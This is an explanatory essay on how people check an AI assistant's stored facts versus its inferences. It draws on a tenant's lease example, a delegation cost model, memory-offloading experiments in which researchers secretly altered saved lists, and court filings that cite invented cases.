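# Checking stored facts and checking machine-made inferences

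## What is the difference between checking a stored fact and checking an inference?

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a shopping list, a pocket calculator or another agent, to reduce the mental work of a task. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Risko and Gilbert defined the term more narrowly, tying it to physical action, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated image or programming a phone to give a reminder of an appointment. They also proposed a metacognitive account of offloading, based on how people judge their own thinking. The wider definition suits present-day aids better, because typing a question to an AI assistant takes almost no physical action and can hand over nearly all of the thinking.

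Memory offloading is probably the most common form of cognitive offloading, according to *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* (Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues, 2021). It relies on an external store, a record outside the head meant to return what someone put into it. One of the paper's laboratory tasks uses a very simple store. Participants drag 25 numbered circles off a screen in order. Ten of the circles must leave by a particular edge, which a coloured cue shows for two seconds. A participant can memorise the edge, or can immediately move the circle next to it as a reminder that can later be read at a glance.

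Handing over reasoning differs from handing over memory because the result is something nobody put in. Findings about memory may therefore not apply to reasoning. Meyerhoff and colleagues gave 65 students the circle task and a second task, in which the students copied a pattern of coloured squares and could look back at the original as often as they liked. How much a student offloaded in one task did not predict how much they offloaded in the other, even though both were memory tasks.

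### The lease

Suppose a tenant gives an AI assistant the text of a lease and asks for the notice period. The assistant answers that it is two months. The tenant opens the lease, finds the notice clause and reads the same figure. The check takes a minute and requires no legal training.

The tenant then asks whether to stay or go, and the assistant recommends ending the lease now. No clause in the lease can confirm that this is good advice, because that depends on the law (whether notice given today ends the duty to pay rent, and on what date), the market (what a similar flat will cost in two months) and the tenant's own plans, some of which the assistant has never received.

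The notice period is a stored fact, a statement that someone can compare with a record that exists independently of the aid. The recommendation is an inference, a conclusion, explanation or recommendation that the aid derived and that no existing record states. Either may be wrong. The same sentence can change from one kind to the other, because the difference is whether an independent record exists. A forecast of September rents is an inference in July, but by October anyone can compare it with the rents that landlords charged.

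*VERISCORE* (2024), a method for scoring the accuracy of long answers written by language models, makes a similar distinction. It treats a claim as verifiable if it describes a single event or state, and it excludes advice, fiction and subjective opinion. In the tenant's conversation, it would check the notice period and skip the recommendation, so a perfect score would not settle the question the tenant most needs answered.

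### What a check costs

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether an answer is correct. It places verifiability on a spectrum, where an answer's position depends on the task, any explanation given with the answer and the person checking it. The time, effort and skill needed to check an output therefore vary from user to user. A housing lawyer who knows the neighbourhood could assess the advice to leave fairly quickly, while a tenant who cannot read the language of the lease would struggle to check even the notice clause.

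*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this cost separately from the cost of doing the work. Let $C_w$ be the cost of doing a task oneself and $C_a$ the cost of using the AI. Let $C_v(s)$ be the cost of checking with effort $s$, $p_a$ the chance that the AI is right, and $\phi(s)$ the chance that effort $s$ exposes an error if there is one. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The expected cost of delegating is then

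$$C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w,$$

and delegating with a check is cheaper than working alone only when

$$C_a + C_v(s) < C_w\,[1-(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)].$$

Suppose that searching the whole lease for the notice period takes 30 minutes, that the assistant is right nine times in ten, and that a check catches every error. Delegating then saves time if asking and checking together take less than 27 minutes. Asking the question and reading one clause takes two or three minutes, so delegating saves a lot of time. Now suppose that working out whether to leave takes the tenant ten hours, and that the assistant is right eight times in ten. Asking and checking must together take less than eight hours. A careful check of the law, the rents and the tenant's plans could easily take longer than that, in which case the tenant would have done better to start without the assistant.

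The expression includes only the worker's effort, and accepting the answer unread always takes the least effort. It leaves out the harm caused by undetected errors, and the reason to check is to prevent that harm.

### A claim in three steps

The contrast between the two kinds of answer leads to a claim about what people risk when they hand over reasoning:

1. Almost anyone can check a stored fact cheaply, by looking at the record.
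2. Most inferences have no such record, and judging them takes much of the knowledge that it took to derive them.
3. A user who delegates reasoning may therefore lose the means of noticing that the aid is wrong.

Checking a single stored fact takes little effort, but there may be a great many to check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research in which scientists direct AI agents by conversation, points out that comparing a literature summary with the original papers takes considerable time. Records can also be hard to get, for example because they are behind a paywall or in a landlord's filing cabinet.

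The second step also has exceptions in the other direction, because some inferences are easy to check. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model had to derive the count, but a child can refute it by looking at the word. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, calls short tests like this bounded checks, as opposed to unbounded checks, which take roughly the skill needed to do the work. Whether the second step holds depends on how many of the inferences people delegate have a bounded check, which is an empirical question.

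The third step depends on what the tenant would have had without the assistant. A tenant who has worked through the decision has their own answer to compare with the assistant's, and knows which premise it rests on, perhaps a guess about next spring's rents. A tenant who receives only the conclusion has neither. The word "lose" best fits someone who could have worked through the decision but received only the conclusion. A tenant who could never have judged the matter loses no ability by asking, but does get an answer of unknown quality. Either tenant may still get some evidence elsewhere, for instance from a friend who works in housing or from how the move turns out.

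### Facts that a language model generates

A language model learns the statistical distribution of a huge body of text and produces plausible new text from what it has learned, so it is misleading to picture an assistant as a very large notebook. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chat systems, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The systems gave three different titles, all wrong, and none gave the right year.

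Nothing about a person's name or career indicates a birthday, so a model cannot work out a date it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a minimum error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A generated fact still counts as a stored fact as defined above, because the definition depends on the independent record and not on how the aid produced its answer. A university library holds the dissertation regardless of what a chatbot outputs about it. But the user cannot assume that the chatbot will return exactly what was put into it, as a notebook would.

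Many assistants now search the web or read supplied documents before they answer, as the tenant's assistant did with the lease. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, this reduces errors in factual lookups but does not prevent wrong inferences from correct data. It therefore mostly improves the answers that users could already check. For example, an assistant can quote the notice clause word for word and still give the tenant bad advice.

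### Answers that mix the two

Real answers usually mix facts and inferences. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of a tool that writes answers from comments on the discussion site Reddit, cites a sentence that advises a customer to call their provider because a charge may be reversible and because other users report success after disputing it. The audit counts three claims in this sentence. The report about other users is a stored fact, which can be checked against the comments. The provider's terms might settle whether the charge is reversible. The advice to call is an inference that draws on both. A reply to the tenant could have the same structure: "Since you only need to give two months' notice and rents are falling, you should leave now."

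Longer outputs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) built *DEER*, a test for AI systems that search the web and write expert reports. They check each claim that rests on outside evidence against its source. They grade the report's overall quality separately, using 101 scoring items and guidance from domain experts, because they think evaluators without domain knowledge miss subtle errors and omissions. Two human raters who compared 100 claims with their sources agreed well (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both had a master's degree or equivalent experience in the field, so the figure doesn't show how well lay readers would agree.

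Citations do not show readers which claims are stored facts and which are inferences. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims that outside evidence could settle had their own citation. The rest relied on sources cited elsewhere in the text. In one example, a report cites a source for the statement that certain solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in the laboratory, and later adds, without a citation, that the higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. Han and colleagues' procedure compares the later sentence with the earlier source. The sentence is a stored fact if the source contains the point. Otherwise the verdict is "not supported", and the reader still has to work out whether the conclusion is true. A reader who has confirmed the 45% figure may well feel that the whole passage has been checked.

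### Being unable to check and not checking

Overreliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. A tenant may do this because they are unable to judge the advice to leave. In the notation used earlier, their $\phi(s)$ stays near zero at any effort they can manage. Another tenant may have the lease in a drawer but never read it. This tenant has chosen $s = 0$, although a minute's effort would have exposed the error.

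Users report both conditions. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in knowledge work. Fifty-eight described barriers to inspecting the output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. Forty-four cited lack of time, including a sales representative who had a daily quota to meet and little time to consider the results. Fifty-five thought the task too trivial for critical thought. The two conditions can also occur together. Some participants doubted their own ability to do tasks such as writing a legal letter, and so accepted the tool's output by default. These self-reports don't measure how many errors got through for either reason.

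For *How People Check Claude's Work* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic interviewed 129 users of its Claude models. Lack of subject expertise was the most common obstacle to checking among the 62 who named one, although Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's recommendations. The interviewees were volunteers from a course on using AI, and most were experienced users, so one would expect them to be unusually willing to check.

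Records of behaviour are harder to interpret than interviews. Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude for its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). When Claude had produced something like a document or code, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) and to question its reasoning (by 3.1 points). But checks made outside the conversation, such as running the code or consulting the lease, were not recorded. Even when a user made no check, it is impossible to tell from the transcript whether they were unable to or did not bother.

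An experiment can separate the two by changing people's incentive to check but not their skill. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 114 participants solve mazes with help from a simulated AI and varied the payment for a correct answer. Overreliance fell as the payment rose. Higher pay doesn't make anyone better at mazes, so at least some participants must already have been able to catch the errors. A bonus might likewise get the tenant to open the drawer, but it would not supply the knowledge of housing law and local rents needed to judge the advice. The tenant would have to study or ask someone who already has that knowledge.

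## How do models of memory offloading say people judge an aid's reliability?

Whether a task is worth delegating, and how carefully to check the result, depends on how likely the aid is to be right. The tenant doesn't know that likelihood and has only an impression of how often the assistant gets such things right, based on its earlier answers and what other people say about it. Reliability monitoring means forming and updating such a belief. Psychologists have studied it mostly with simple aids such as saved files and reminders, as part of the larger question of why people use aids at all.

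### The metacognitive model

Much of this research starts from the metacognitive model that Risko and Gilbert proposed in *Cognitive Offloading*, which describes how a person chooses between remembering something and offloading it. Suppose someone has eight things to buy. They have some idea of how well their memory would cope and how well a written list would do, including the trouble of writing it and the risk of leaving it at home. They pick whichever they expect to work better. Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020), in *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, describe the two sides of the comparison as beliefs about one's own memory and beliefs about one's environment, such as the properties of a device.

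The model predicts that people will offload more when there is more to remember or the material is harder, and several experiments have found this. It also allows for mistakes, because the choice depends on what people believe. Someone with a good memory who thinks it is poor will write lists they don't need, and someone who overrates an app will trust it with appointments that it loses. Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* includes among the review's key messages that people offload when they believe it is more efficient than using their own abilities, and that this belief does not always match reality.

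### Choosing an aid and accepting what it returns

The comparison explains why the tenant types a question to the assistant. What the tenant does with the answer is a separate decision. In *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, Arango-Muñoz (2013) named deciding whether to use one's own mind or the external aid the selection problem, and deciding whether to accept what comes back the endorsement problem.

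People also have to decide whether to endorse what their own memory supplies. In one of Arango-Muñoz's examples, a person's memory supplies the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the person decides not to believe it. Arango-Muñoz answers both problems by proposing that people monitor their own memory and that this monitoring produces feelings, which guide the decision. A person who hears the question "What is the capital of Spain?" may feel that they know the answer before they recall the word "Madrid", and so they search their memory instead of using their phone. By one estimate that the paper cites, the feeling takes 300 to 500 milliseconds to form, less time than it takes to retrieve the item. Once they have an answer, a feeling of confidence or doubt helps them decide whether to accept it.

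Michaelian's earlier *Metacognition and Endorsement* asked the stricter question of how people can form beliefs in an acceptable way when they rely on real sources, which deliver both accurate and inaccurate information even when working normally. Arango-Muñoz asks only how people decide whether to accept information, whether or not the resulting belief is justified. A tenant who accepts an answer without doubt has solved the endorsement problem in Arango-Muñoz's sense, but may still have no good reason to believe the answer.

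*On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when someone secretly alters a saved list. It divides endorsement, the decision whether to accept what a store returns, into monitoring and control, a distinction borrowed from research on when people volunteer an answer to a quiz question. In monitoring, people sense how likely the returned information is to be correct. They can draw on how familiar it feels, and on their history with external stores in general and with this one in particular. In control, they decide whether to accept the information, given what the situation demands, for example speed or accuracy.

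These two kinds of evidence are not equally available for every answer. A tenant who read the lease a year ago may find "two months" familiar, but the advice to leave can't feel familiar in that way because it is new to the tenant. It can at most seem plausible, so the tenant has to rely more on the assistant's record.

### Experiments that varied the aid's reliability

Weis and Wiese tested the effect of such a record in 2019 with a figure-rotation task. *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* uses the same kind of task, in which participants see two objects in different orientations and judge whether they are identical or mirror images. They can rotate one object in their mind or turn a knob that rotates it on the screen. According to Pereira and colleagues, Weis and Wiese varied both how reliably the knob worked and what they told participants about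 its reliability. People used the knob less after its performance dropped, and also when the instructions made it seem worse than it was. So people's beliefs about an aid reflect both their experience with it and what they are told about it.

Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, measured reliance on an aid indirectly, through its effect on memory for something else. Students studied a list of ten words in a computer file for 20 seconds, then either saved the file or closed it without saving. Next they studied a second list, counted backwards in threes and recited as much of the list as they could. If they had saved the first list, they could study it again before being tested on it. In the first experiment, 20 students recalled 43% of the second list after saving the first and 33% after not saving it. Stone and Storm propose that saving a list lets students stop holding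 it in mind, which leaves more capacity for the next one.

In their second experiment, Stone and Storm warned all 48 students that saving did not always work. For one group, every saved file opened. For the other, they had locked the folder, so clicking on a saved file always produced an error message. Students with the working folder again recalled more when they had saved (39%) than when they had not (30%). Students with the locked folder recalled 35% either way. The published article, *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, likewise concludes that saving one file helps people remember the next only if they consider the saving reliable. In a third experiment, with 40 students, the benefit also disappeared when the first list had only two words, presumably because two words are easy to keep in mind.

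The students in the second experiment learned fast. The analysis left out the first two of eight trials as practice, so the students had met two failures at most when the measured trials began. But the folder failed every time, which made learning easy. The figures only partly fit the explanation. Distrust of the folder should lower recall after saving, and recall was lower, at 35% compared with 39%. Distrust should make no difference when nothing has been saved, yet there the group with the locked folder recalled more, at 35% compared with 30%. This second difference accounts for about half of the vanished benefit. Each figure has a standard error of three percentage points, so chance may explain the second difference. Recall of a second list also doesn't show directly what the students believed about the folder.

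Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, looked more closely at what people keep in mind when they trust an aid. Their 320 participants learned word pairs such as DUNE–MANOR and then sorted strings of letters into words and non-words. Whenever DUNE came up, they had to press the space bar and type MANOR. In the first session, two groups always had reminders, which displayed the pairs at the top of the screen. Before the second session, Dupre and Ball told one of these groups that it had a 100% chance of getting reminders again and the other that it had a 50% chance. A third group had no reminders in either session.

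Each session began with a waiting period in which none of the target words could appear. Participants were occasionally asked what they were thinking about. In the second session, the group that expected reminders for certain was thinking about the word pairs 13% to 16% of the times they were asked, compared with 30% to 32% for the group with a 50% chance of reminders and 36% to 45% for the group without reminders. The gap between the last two groups may be due to chance. Up to then, both reminder groups had seen the same perfectly reliable reminders, so the difference between them came from what Dupre and Ball had told them. But telling participants to expect reminders was not enough by itself, because in the first session, before anyone had seen the reminders work, those who expected them thought about the word pairs about as often as those who did not.

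Dupre and Ball then withheld the reminders from half of the participants. Those who had counted on them fully responded correctly to 15% of the target words, compared with 21% in the 50% group and 29% among people who had never had reminders. With reminders on the screen, both reminder groups had scored about 75%. The statistical evidence for the difference between 29% and 15% is weak, and Dupre and Ball call it suggestive. The evidence from participants' thoughts is much stronger. It supports a distinction between duplicative offloading, in which people keep something in mind as well as in the external store, and substitutive offloading, in which they rely on the store alone. Trust seems to move people towards substitutive offloading, which leaves them with less in their own memory to compare with what the aid returns.

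Participants in these two studies never had to make such a comparison, because neither aid ever returned a wrong word. The locked folder returned an error message, and the missing reminders left a blank space. The experiments therefore show how perceived reliability affects the decision to rely on an aid, which is part of the selection problem, but they provide much less evidence about endorsement.

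### Confidence in one's own memory

More of the research concerns people's beliefs about their own memory than their beliefs about the aid. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) had 27 people learn lists of 40 word pairs, half of them easy and half difficult. Participants could save up to 20 pairs from each list on the computer, and they tended to save the difficult ones. In the test they saw the first word of a pair and typed the second, gaining 20 points for a correct answer and losing 20 for a wrong one. On half of the trials they could give up three points for help. If they had saved the pair, the computer then displayed the first two letters of the answer.

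Hu and colleagues built a mathematical model of the decision to ask for help. Let $P$ be the chance of recalling the word unaided and $h$ the amount by which the person expects the hint to raise that chance. The expected scores without and with a hint are

$$E_{\text{without}} = 20P - 20(1-P)$$

$$E_{\text{with}} = 20(P+h) - 20(1-P-h) - 3.$$

The second exceeds the first by $40h - 3$, so asking for help is the better choice when $h$ is greater than 0.075. The researchers compared versions of the model in which $h$ stays constant, rises with $P$ or falls as $P$ rises. The findings fit the last version, in which people expect more from a hint when their own memory for the word is weak. In the later experiments, participants' confidence in their memory also predicted when they would use the saved information.

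In the model, $h$ cannot fall below zero because, according to Hu and colleagues, a hint should not make memory worse. This is true of their experiment, where the letters on the screen were always correct, but it would not be true of an aid that makes mistakes. If someone would recall 80% of the words unaided but accepts every answer from an aid that is right 60% of the time, $h$ is −0.2 and the person loses an average of 11 points per request for help, a loss the model cannot represent.

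Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, found the link with confidence in a shorter version of the circle-dragging task, with three special circles out of ten. At first the circles were fixed in place, so the 363 participants had to rely on memory. Later they could set reminders by moving the circles. Boldt and Gilbert explained how to do this to 188 participants and left the other 175 to discover it. In both groups, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, whatever their actual ability. The task gave no feedback about errors, so participants had to judge their memory for themselves. They did not need to judge the reminder's reliability, because a circle stays where it is put.

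Changing people's confidence in their memory changes how much they offload in some tasks but not in others. In a study of 159 students, Grinschgl and colleagues falsely told some that they had done worse than about four fifths of other students on three memory tests, and others that they had done better than about four fifths. A control group received no results. The false results changed how students rated their own memory, but not how much they offloaded when they then copied a pattern of coloured squares. Students given the bad results still reported offloading more, which is a reason to be careful with self-reports in this field. *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (2024) likewise found that people who underrated their memory did not offload more often than others. But in an earlier experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, encouraging feedback and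 easy practice trials raised confidence and reduced the use of reminders.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tried to make people's beliefs more accurate. Participants in their circle task could earn ten points for each target circle they remembered unaided, or a smaller number if they used reminders. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% right with reminders should be indifferent between ten points unaided and six points with reminders. In general the break-even value is

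$$10 \times \frac{\text{accuracy from memory}}{\text{accuracy with reminders}}.$$

Comparing the value at which a person should switch with the value at which they actually switch shows whether they use reminders too much or too little. In earlier studies, most people used them too much.

The training consisted of five practice trials in which participants predicted how well they would remember and then found out how well they had done. In a first experiment with 164 people, this made later predictions more accurate and brought the use of reminders closer to the best strategy. In a second experiment with 416 people, the training had the same effects, but making predictions without feedback did not help. In an earlier study, nine training trials had improved predictions but not the use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert added a cash bonus for high scorers and a more sensitive measure of bias,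 either of which might explain the difference.

People learned about their own memory from the training, but little about the reminders, which hardly ever failed. In the first experiment, Ngai and Gilbert even excluded 11 people who scored below 70% when they had to use reminders. The training also depended on scores, which the computer could give because it was programmed with the right edge for every circle. Nobody could give the tenant a similar score after five pieces of advice about housing.

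### Five assumptions about monitoring

A user's belief about an aid can follow its real reliability in the way these studies suggest if five things are true:

1. The aid's failures are visible to the user.
2. They show soon after the user has relied on the aid.
3. The user can trace them to the aid, and does not mistake them for their own errors or bad luck.
4. Noticing them does not take the skill that the user has delegated.
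5. The aid's past reliability predicts its next output.

The researchers come closest to stating the assumption about past reliability. Pereira and colleagues name a person's history with a store among the things that can inform endorsement. Dupre and Ball explain their results by saying that participants updated their beliefs as they gained experience with the reminders. Both describe how people use past experience, but that experience may not be a good guide. In Stone and Storm's experiment it was a perfect guide, because the folder either always worked or never did. Dupre and Ball's reminders worked throughout the first session, but the researchers then deliberately withheld them from half of the participants, which left people who had been sure of the reminders with little else to rely on.

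Failures are visible, prompt and easy to trace mostly because of how the tasks are set up. Stone and Storm write that students adjusted when the technology did not act as it should, which assumes that the students could see this. They could, because an error message appeared about a minute after they had saved the file. It stated that they had no access to the file, so no student could have blamed their own memory. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, participants received feedback immediately after every answer, and since the hints were always correct, any error had to be the participant's own. Hu and colleagues also explicitly assume that a hint cannot do harm. This goes further than assuming that failures are visible, because it leaves no harmful failures to notice.

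None of these papers states as a general condition that people can notice an aid's failures without the skill they delegated to it. The condition holds for the locked folder, since a student who has forgotten every word on the list can still see that the file won't open. It holds less well when the file opens but contains a wrong word. According to Pereira and colleagues, people may judge such a word partly by whether it feels familiar, and that feeling comes from the memory they were trying to spare. Someone who expected to have the file, and so studied the words less carefully, will find it harder to tell a wrong word from a right one. The condition can therefore fail even for simple storage, unless the person has a second copy to look at.

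People may not track failures well, even when they are easy to see. Weis and Kunde (2024), in *When feedback backfires*, suggest that people sometimes choose a poor strategy because they cannot continuously and correctly monitor how well each one performs. They also report that telling people their results can make the choice worse.

The knob in Weis and Wiese's experiment differs from the other aids because it stores nothing. It rotates a figure, and there is no earlier record to check the result against. Yet all five assumptions can hold for an aid like this, which does part of the user's thinking. The figure moves on the screen as the user turns the knob, so the user sees at once if it sticks or goes the wrong way. The fault is plainly in the device, and anyone can see it, even without being good at mental rotation. If the knob has stuck several times, it will probably stick again.

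A small change to the device would remove this advantage. Suppose it displayed only the finished view and occasionally replaced the figure with its mirror image. The user would see a normal figure, compare it with the other one and give the wrong answer. If someone told them the answer was wrong, they would not know whether the device or their own comparison was at fault. To find out, they would have to rotate the original figure in their head.

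## How well do people catch errors in stored facts?

The locked folder and the missing reminders were obvious failures. Psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada have studied a less obvious one, in which a saved list opens as usual but contains a word its owner never typed. They tested how often people endorse the extra word.

### A word added to a list

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues secretly edited people's lists in three experiments. In the first, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed each word into a text file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards aloud in sevens. When it came back on, they wrote the words on paper with the file open in front of them, and rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that they had heard each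 one. The researchers did not change the first three lists. While the students were counting after the fourth, a researcher used a linked computer to insert an extra word, at the top of the list for half of them and in the middle for the rest.

The conditions favoured detection. The extra word had no connection with the others, typing a word helps people remember it, and the students saw the file again less than a minute later. Even so, all 72 copied the extra word onto the paper. This is weaker evidence that they missed the error than it seems, because 19 of them gave the word a confidence of 0%. They may have thought that the task was to copy the file, and writing down one more word took almost no effort.

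The other measures are more informative. Average confidence in the extra word was 46% when it was at the top of the list and 79% when it was in the middle, compared with 89% for the words that the students had really heard. Risko and colleagues then asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, and 56% of the top group and 86% of the middle group gave no sign of having noticed the extra word. Finally, the researchers revealed that they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. 53% of the top group and 28% of the middle group succeeded. Guessing would have succeeded about 5% of the time, so the students remembered something of the list, but most of the middle group picked a word that they had really heard.

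The second experiment tested how the altered file affected students' memory. After copying out the final list, 40 students counted backwards again and then took a surprise test without the file. Sixty per cent recognised the extra word as one they had heard on that list. They recognised 66% of the genuine words from the list, 40% of the words from the previous list and 2.5% of new words. Even among the students who had rated the extra word below 50% while copying it, 42% now accepted it. By then they had read it in the file and written it down, so it probably felt familiar, and they may have mistaken the source of that familiarity.

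The 120 students in the third experiment did no copying. They saw words on the screen one at a time and judged whether they had heard each one, with the file available. About 78% accepted the extra word added to their file. In a later test without the file, the same students accepted only 4% of completely new words, so the extra word was believable because it was in their own file. Those who accepted a word added in the middle took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in the same position, which may mean that some hesitated. The advantage of the top position largely disappeared, as 27% picked out a word added there and 18% picked out a word added in the middle, a difference that chance could explain.

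Each participant encountered only one extra word, so the estimates are rough. Average confidence in a word added to the middle was 79% in the first experiment and 50% in the second, although the two procedures were almost identical up to that point.

### What a warning changes

Pereira and colleagues repeated the procedure and tried two ways of making people more wary. In their first experiment, they told 32 students after the fourth list that the researchers had added a word to the file, and then added a word to the fifth list too. In the second, with 160 people online, they told only half of the participants about the added word. They also used a stricter test, asking people to type only the words they believed they had seen. In the third, with another 160 people, they told half of them before the fourth list that they would not have their file during the test, but everyone got the file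 back with an extra word in it.

| Experiment and group | Accepted the extra word | Accepted the genuine word before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before the notice | 94% | 100% |
| 1, after the notice | 72% | 100% |
| 2, before the notice | 78% | 93% |
| 2, after the notice | 41% | 90% |
| 2, no notice, fourth list | 65% | 94% |
| 2, no notice, fifth list | 58% | 88% |
| 3, expected to have the file | 66% | 94% |
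| 3, expected not to have it | 44% | 91% |

Both warnings helped, and neither made people reject the genuine words. But 23 of the 32 students in the first experiment accepted the second extra word just after learning about the first. Even after a warning, some people suspected an extra word but could not identify it. When Pereira and colleagues asked the students in the first experiment, 66% suspected that the fifth list contained an extra word, but only 34% could say which word it was. In the second experiment, 78% of those who had received the notice suspected an addition and 58% found it.

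The fall from 78% to 41% in the second experiment probably overstates the effect of the notice. The two groups already differed on the fourth list, although the researchers had treated them alike, so comparing the 41% with the other group's 58% on the fifth list is safer. Pereira and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the third experiment. People who expected to lose the file may have learned the words better, or the unexpected return of the file may have made them suspicious. Some of the people who caught the extra word also seem to have been stricter in general, and this kind of strictness throws out correct entries as well as errors. On the first three lists, when nothing was wrong, they had typed only about 80% of the genuine words, compared with more than 90% among those who missed the extra word.

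### Why memory is a poor check on a file

Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, measured how much less of a list people remember when they expect to have it later. Forty students copied red words onto one sheet and blue words onto another, knowing which sheet they would have during the test. In the last of four rounds, the researchers withheld both sheets. The students recalled 42% of the words on the sheet they had expected to have and 78% of the words on the other.

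They also recalled words that were not on the lists. Lu and colleagues had built each list from words that suggest a missing word, as "bed", "rest" and "awake" suggest "sleep". For the sheet they had counted on, 38% of students recalled the missing word, compared with 10% for the other sheet. The figures were 35% and 13% in a repeat with 40 more students, and 40% and 21% in a further experiment where 80 students learned one list at a time.

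Lu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing memory for a list's exact words from memory for its gist, or general theme. Offloading seems to weaken memory for the exact words more. They suggest that gist may still be enough to notice an entry that plainly doesn't belong. A tenant who remembers only that the lease has an ordinary notice period would question an answer of two years, but would have no reason to question three months. Language models produce plausible text, so many of their factual errors are likely to be ones that people can't catch from gist alone.

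Trust in the file adds to the difficulty. Someone who relies on a file expects to have forgotten some of its contents, so the absence of a memory doesn't alarm them. A short calculation shows that this reaction is often reasonable. Let $q$ be the chance that a person remembers a genuine entry, and suppose that nobody remembers an entry that someone else has added. When the person finds an entry they do not remember, the odds that it is false become

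$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1}{1-q}.$$

With the recall rates from Lu and colleagues' first experiment, the multiplier is about 1.7 for a list that people relied on and 4.5 for a list that they tried to learn. If people assume that one entry in a thousand is false, an entry they can't remember is still almost certainly genuine in both cases. If a warning leads them to expect one false word in 20, an unremembered word has about an 8% chance of being false in the first list and 19% in the second. The true chances would be somewhat higher, because recognising a word on a screen is easier than recalling it.

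The notice that Pereira and colleagues gave participants would raise the prior odds. Expecting to lose the file would raise the multiplier if it made people learn the words better. The calculation also shows why a suspicious participant might fail to find the extra word: they will also have forgotten several genuine words, and they have no way to tell the false one from those.

### What a second record adds

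Unlike the tenant with the lease, these participants could not compare the file with the original. The original words were gone, and the only copy they could still see was one that someone had altered. The researchers had the original list, and anyone who could read could have compared it with the file in less than a minute. With that list, nearly all of the participants would presumably have found the extra word.

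The experiments therefore show that a second record makes stored facts easy to check, and that the user's own memory is a poor replacement for it. Someone with a single copy is in much the same position as someone who has received a piece of advice, since both have to judge what the aid returned using only what they already know. But a person can protect a list by keeping another copy, even if they know nothing about its subject, whereas the tenant cannot make advice about housing checkable in that way.

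The other copy also has to be independent of the first. If a phone and a laptop synchronise the same file, an unwanted change on one soon appears on the other, so comparing them won't reveal it. A photograph of the file taken before the change would still show the original contents.

### Court filings with invented cases

A second record helps only if somebody checks it. Citations of earlier decisions in court filings are a good test, because they give the parties' names and the place of publication, so a short search of a legal database will usually show whether the decision exists. AI tools sometimes invent such decisions. By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 cases involving invented material, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

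Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the public database behind this figure, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and a few in which this was only alleged. In October 2026, the legal-data company Vaquill AI (2026) downloaded the database and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and only 587 involved lawyers.

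Lawyers have a duty to get their citations right, and they know where to look up a case, which people without a lawyer may not. But in *Fletcher v. Experian*, an identity theft lawsuit, a lawyer relied on AI to write much or all of a reply brief and did not verify it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026).

The brief in *Fletcher* contained 21 errors, as Mealey's reported in *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026), and the court also objected to the lawyer's evasive answers about them. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in its opinion that it had once considered a special rule on the use of AI. Many of the judges, professors and practitioners who commented thought the rule unnecessary because existing rules already require lawyers to submit accurate information. The court dropped the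 proposal and posted a reminder on its website that lawyers must review all their filings for accuracy. The lawyer in *Fletcher* did not check the brief despite having the training and the duty to do so.

Such cases have become less frequent during 2026. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, lawyers and litigants have fewer inventions to catch, rather than being better at catching them. The counts for recent quarters may also rise as more decisions come to light.

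Charlotin does not consider invented material a major problem, because there are relatively few cases. The database doesn't show how often people check successfully. It omits cases where a lawyer looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, as well as invented cases that nobody catches. The entries do show that thousands of errors got past the people who filed them and that somebody else then found them. Courts are unusually good at finding errors after filing, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for them and the judge has to read the authorities.

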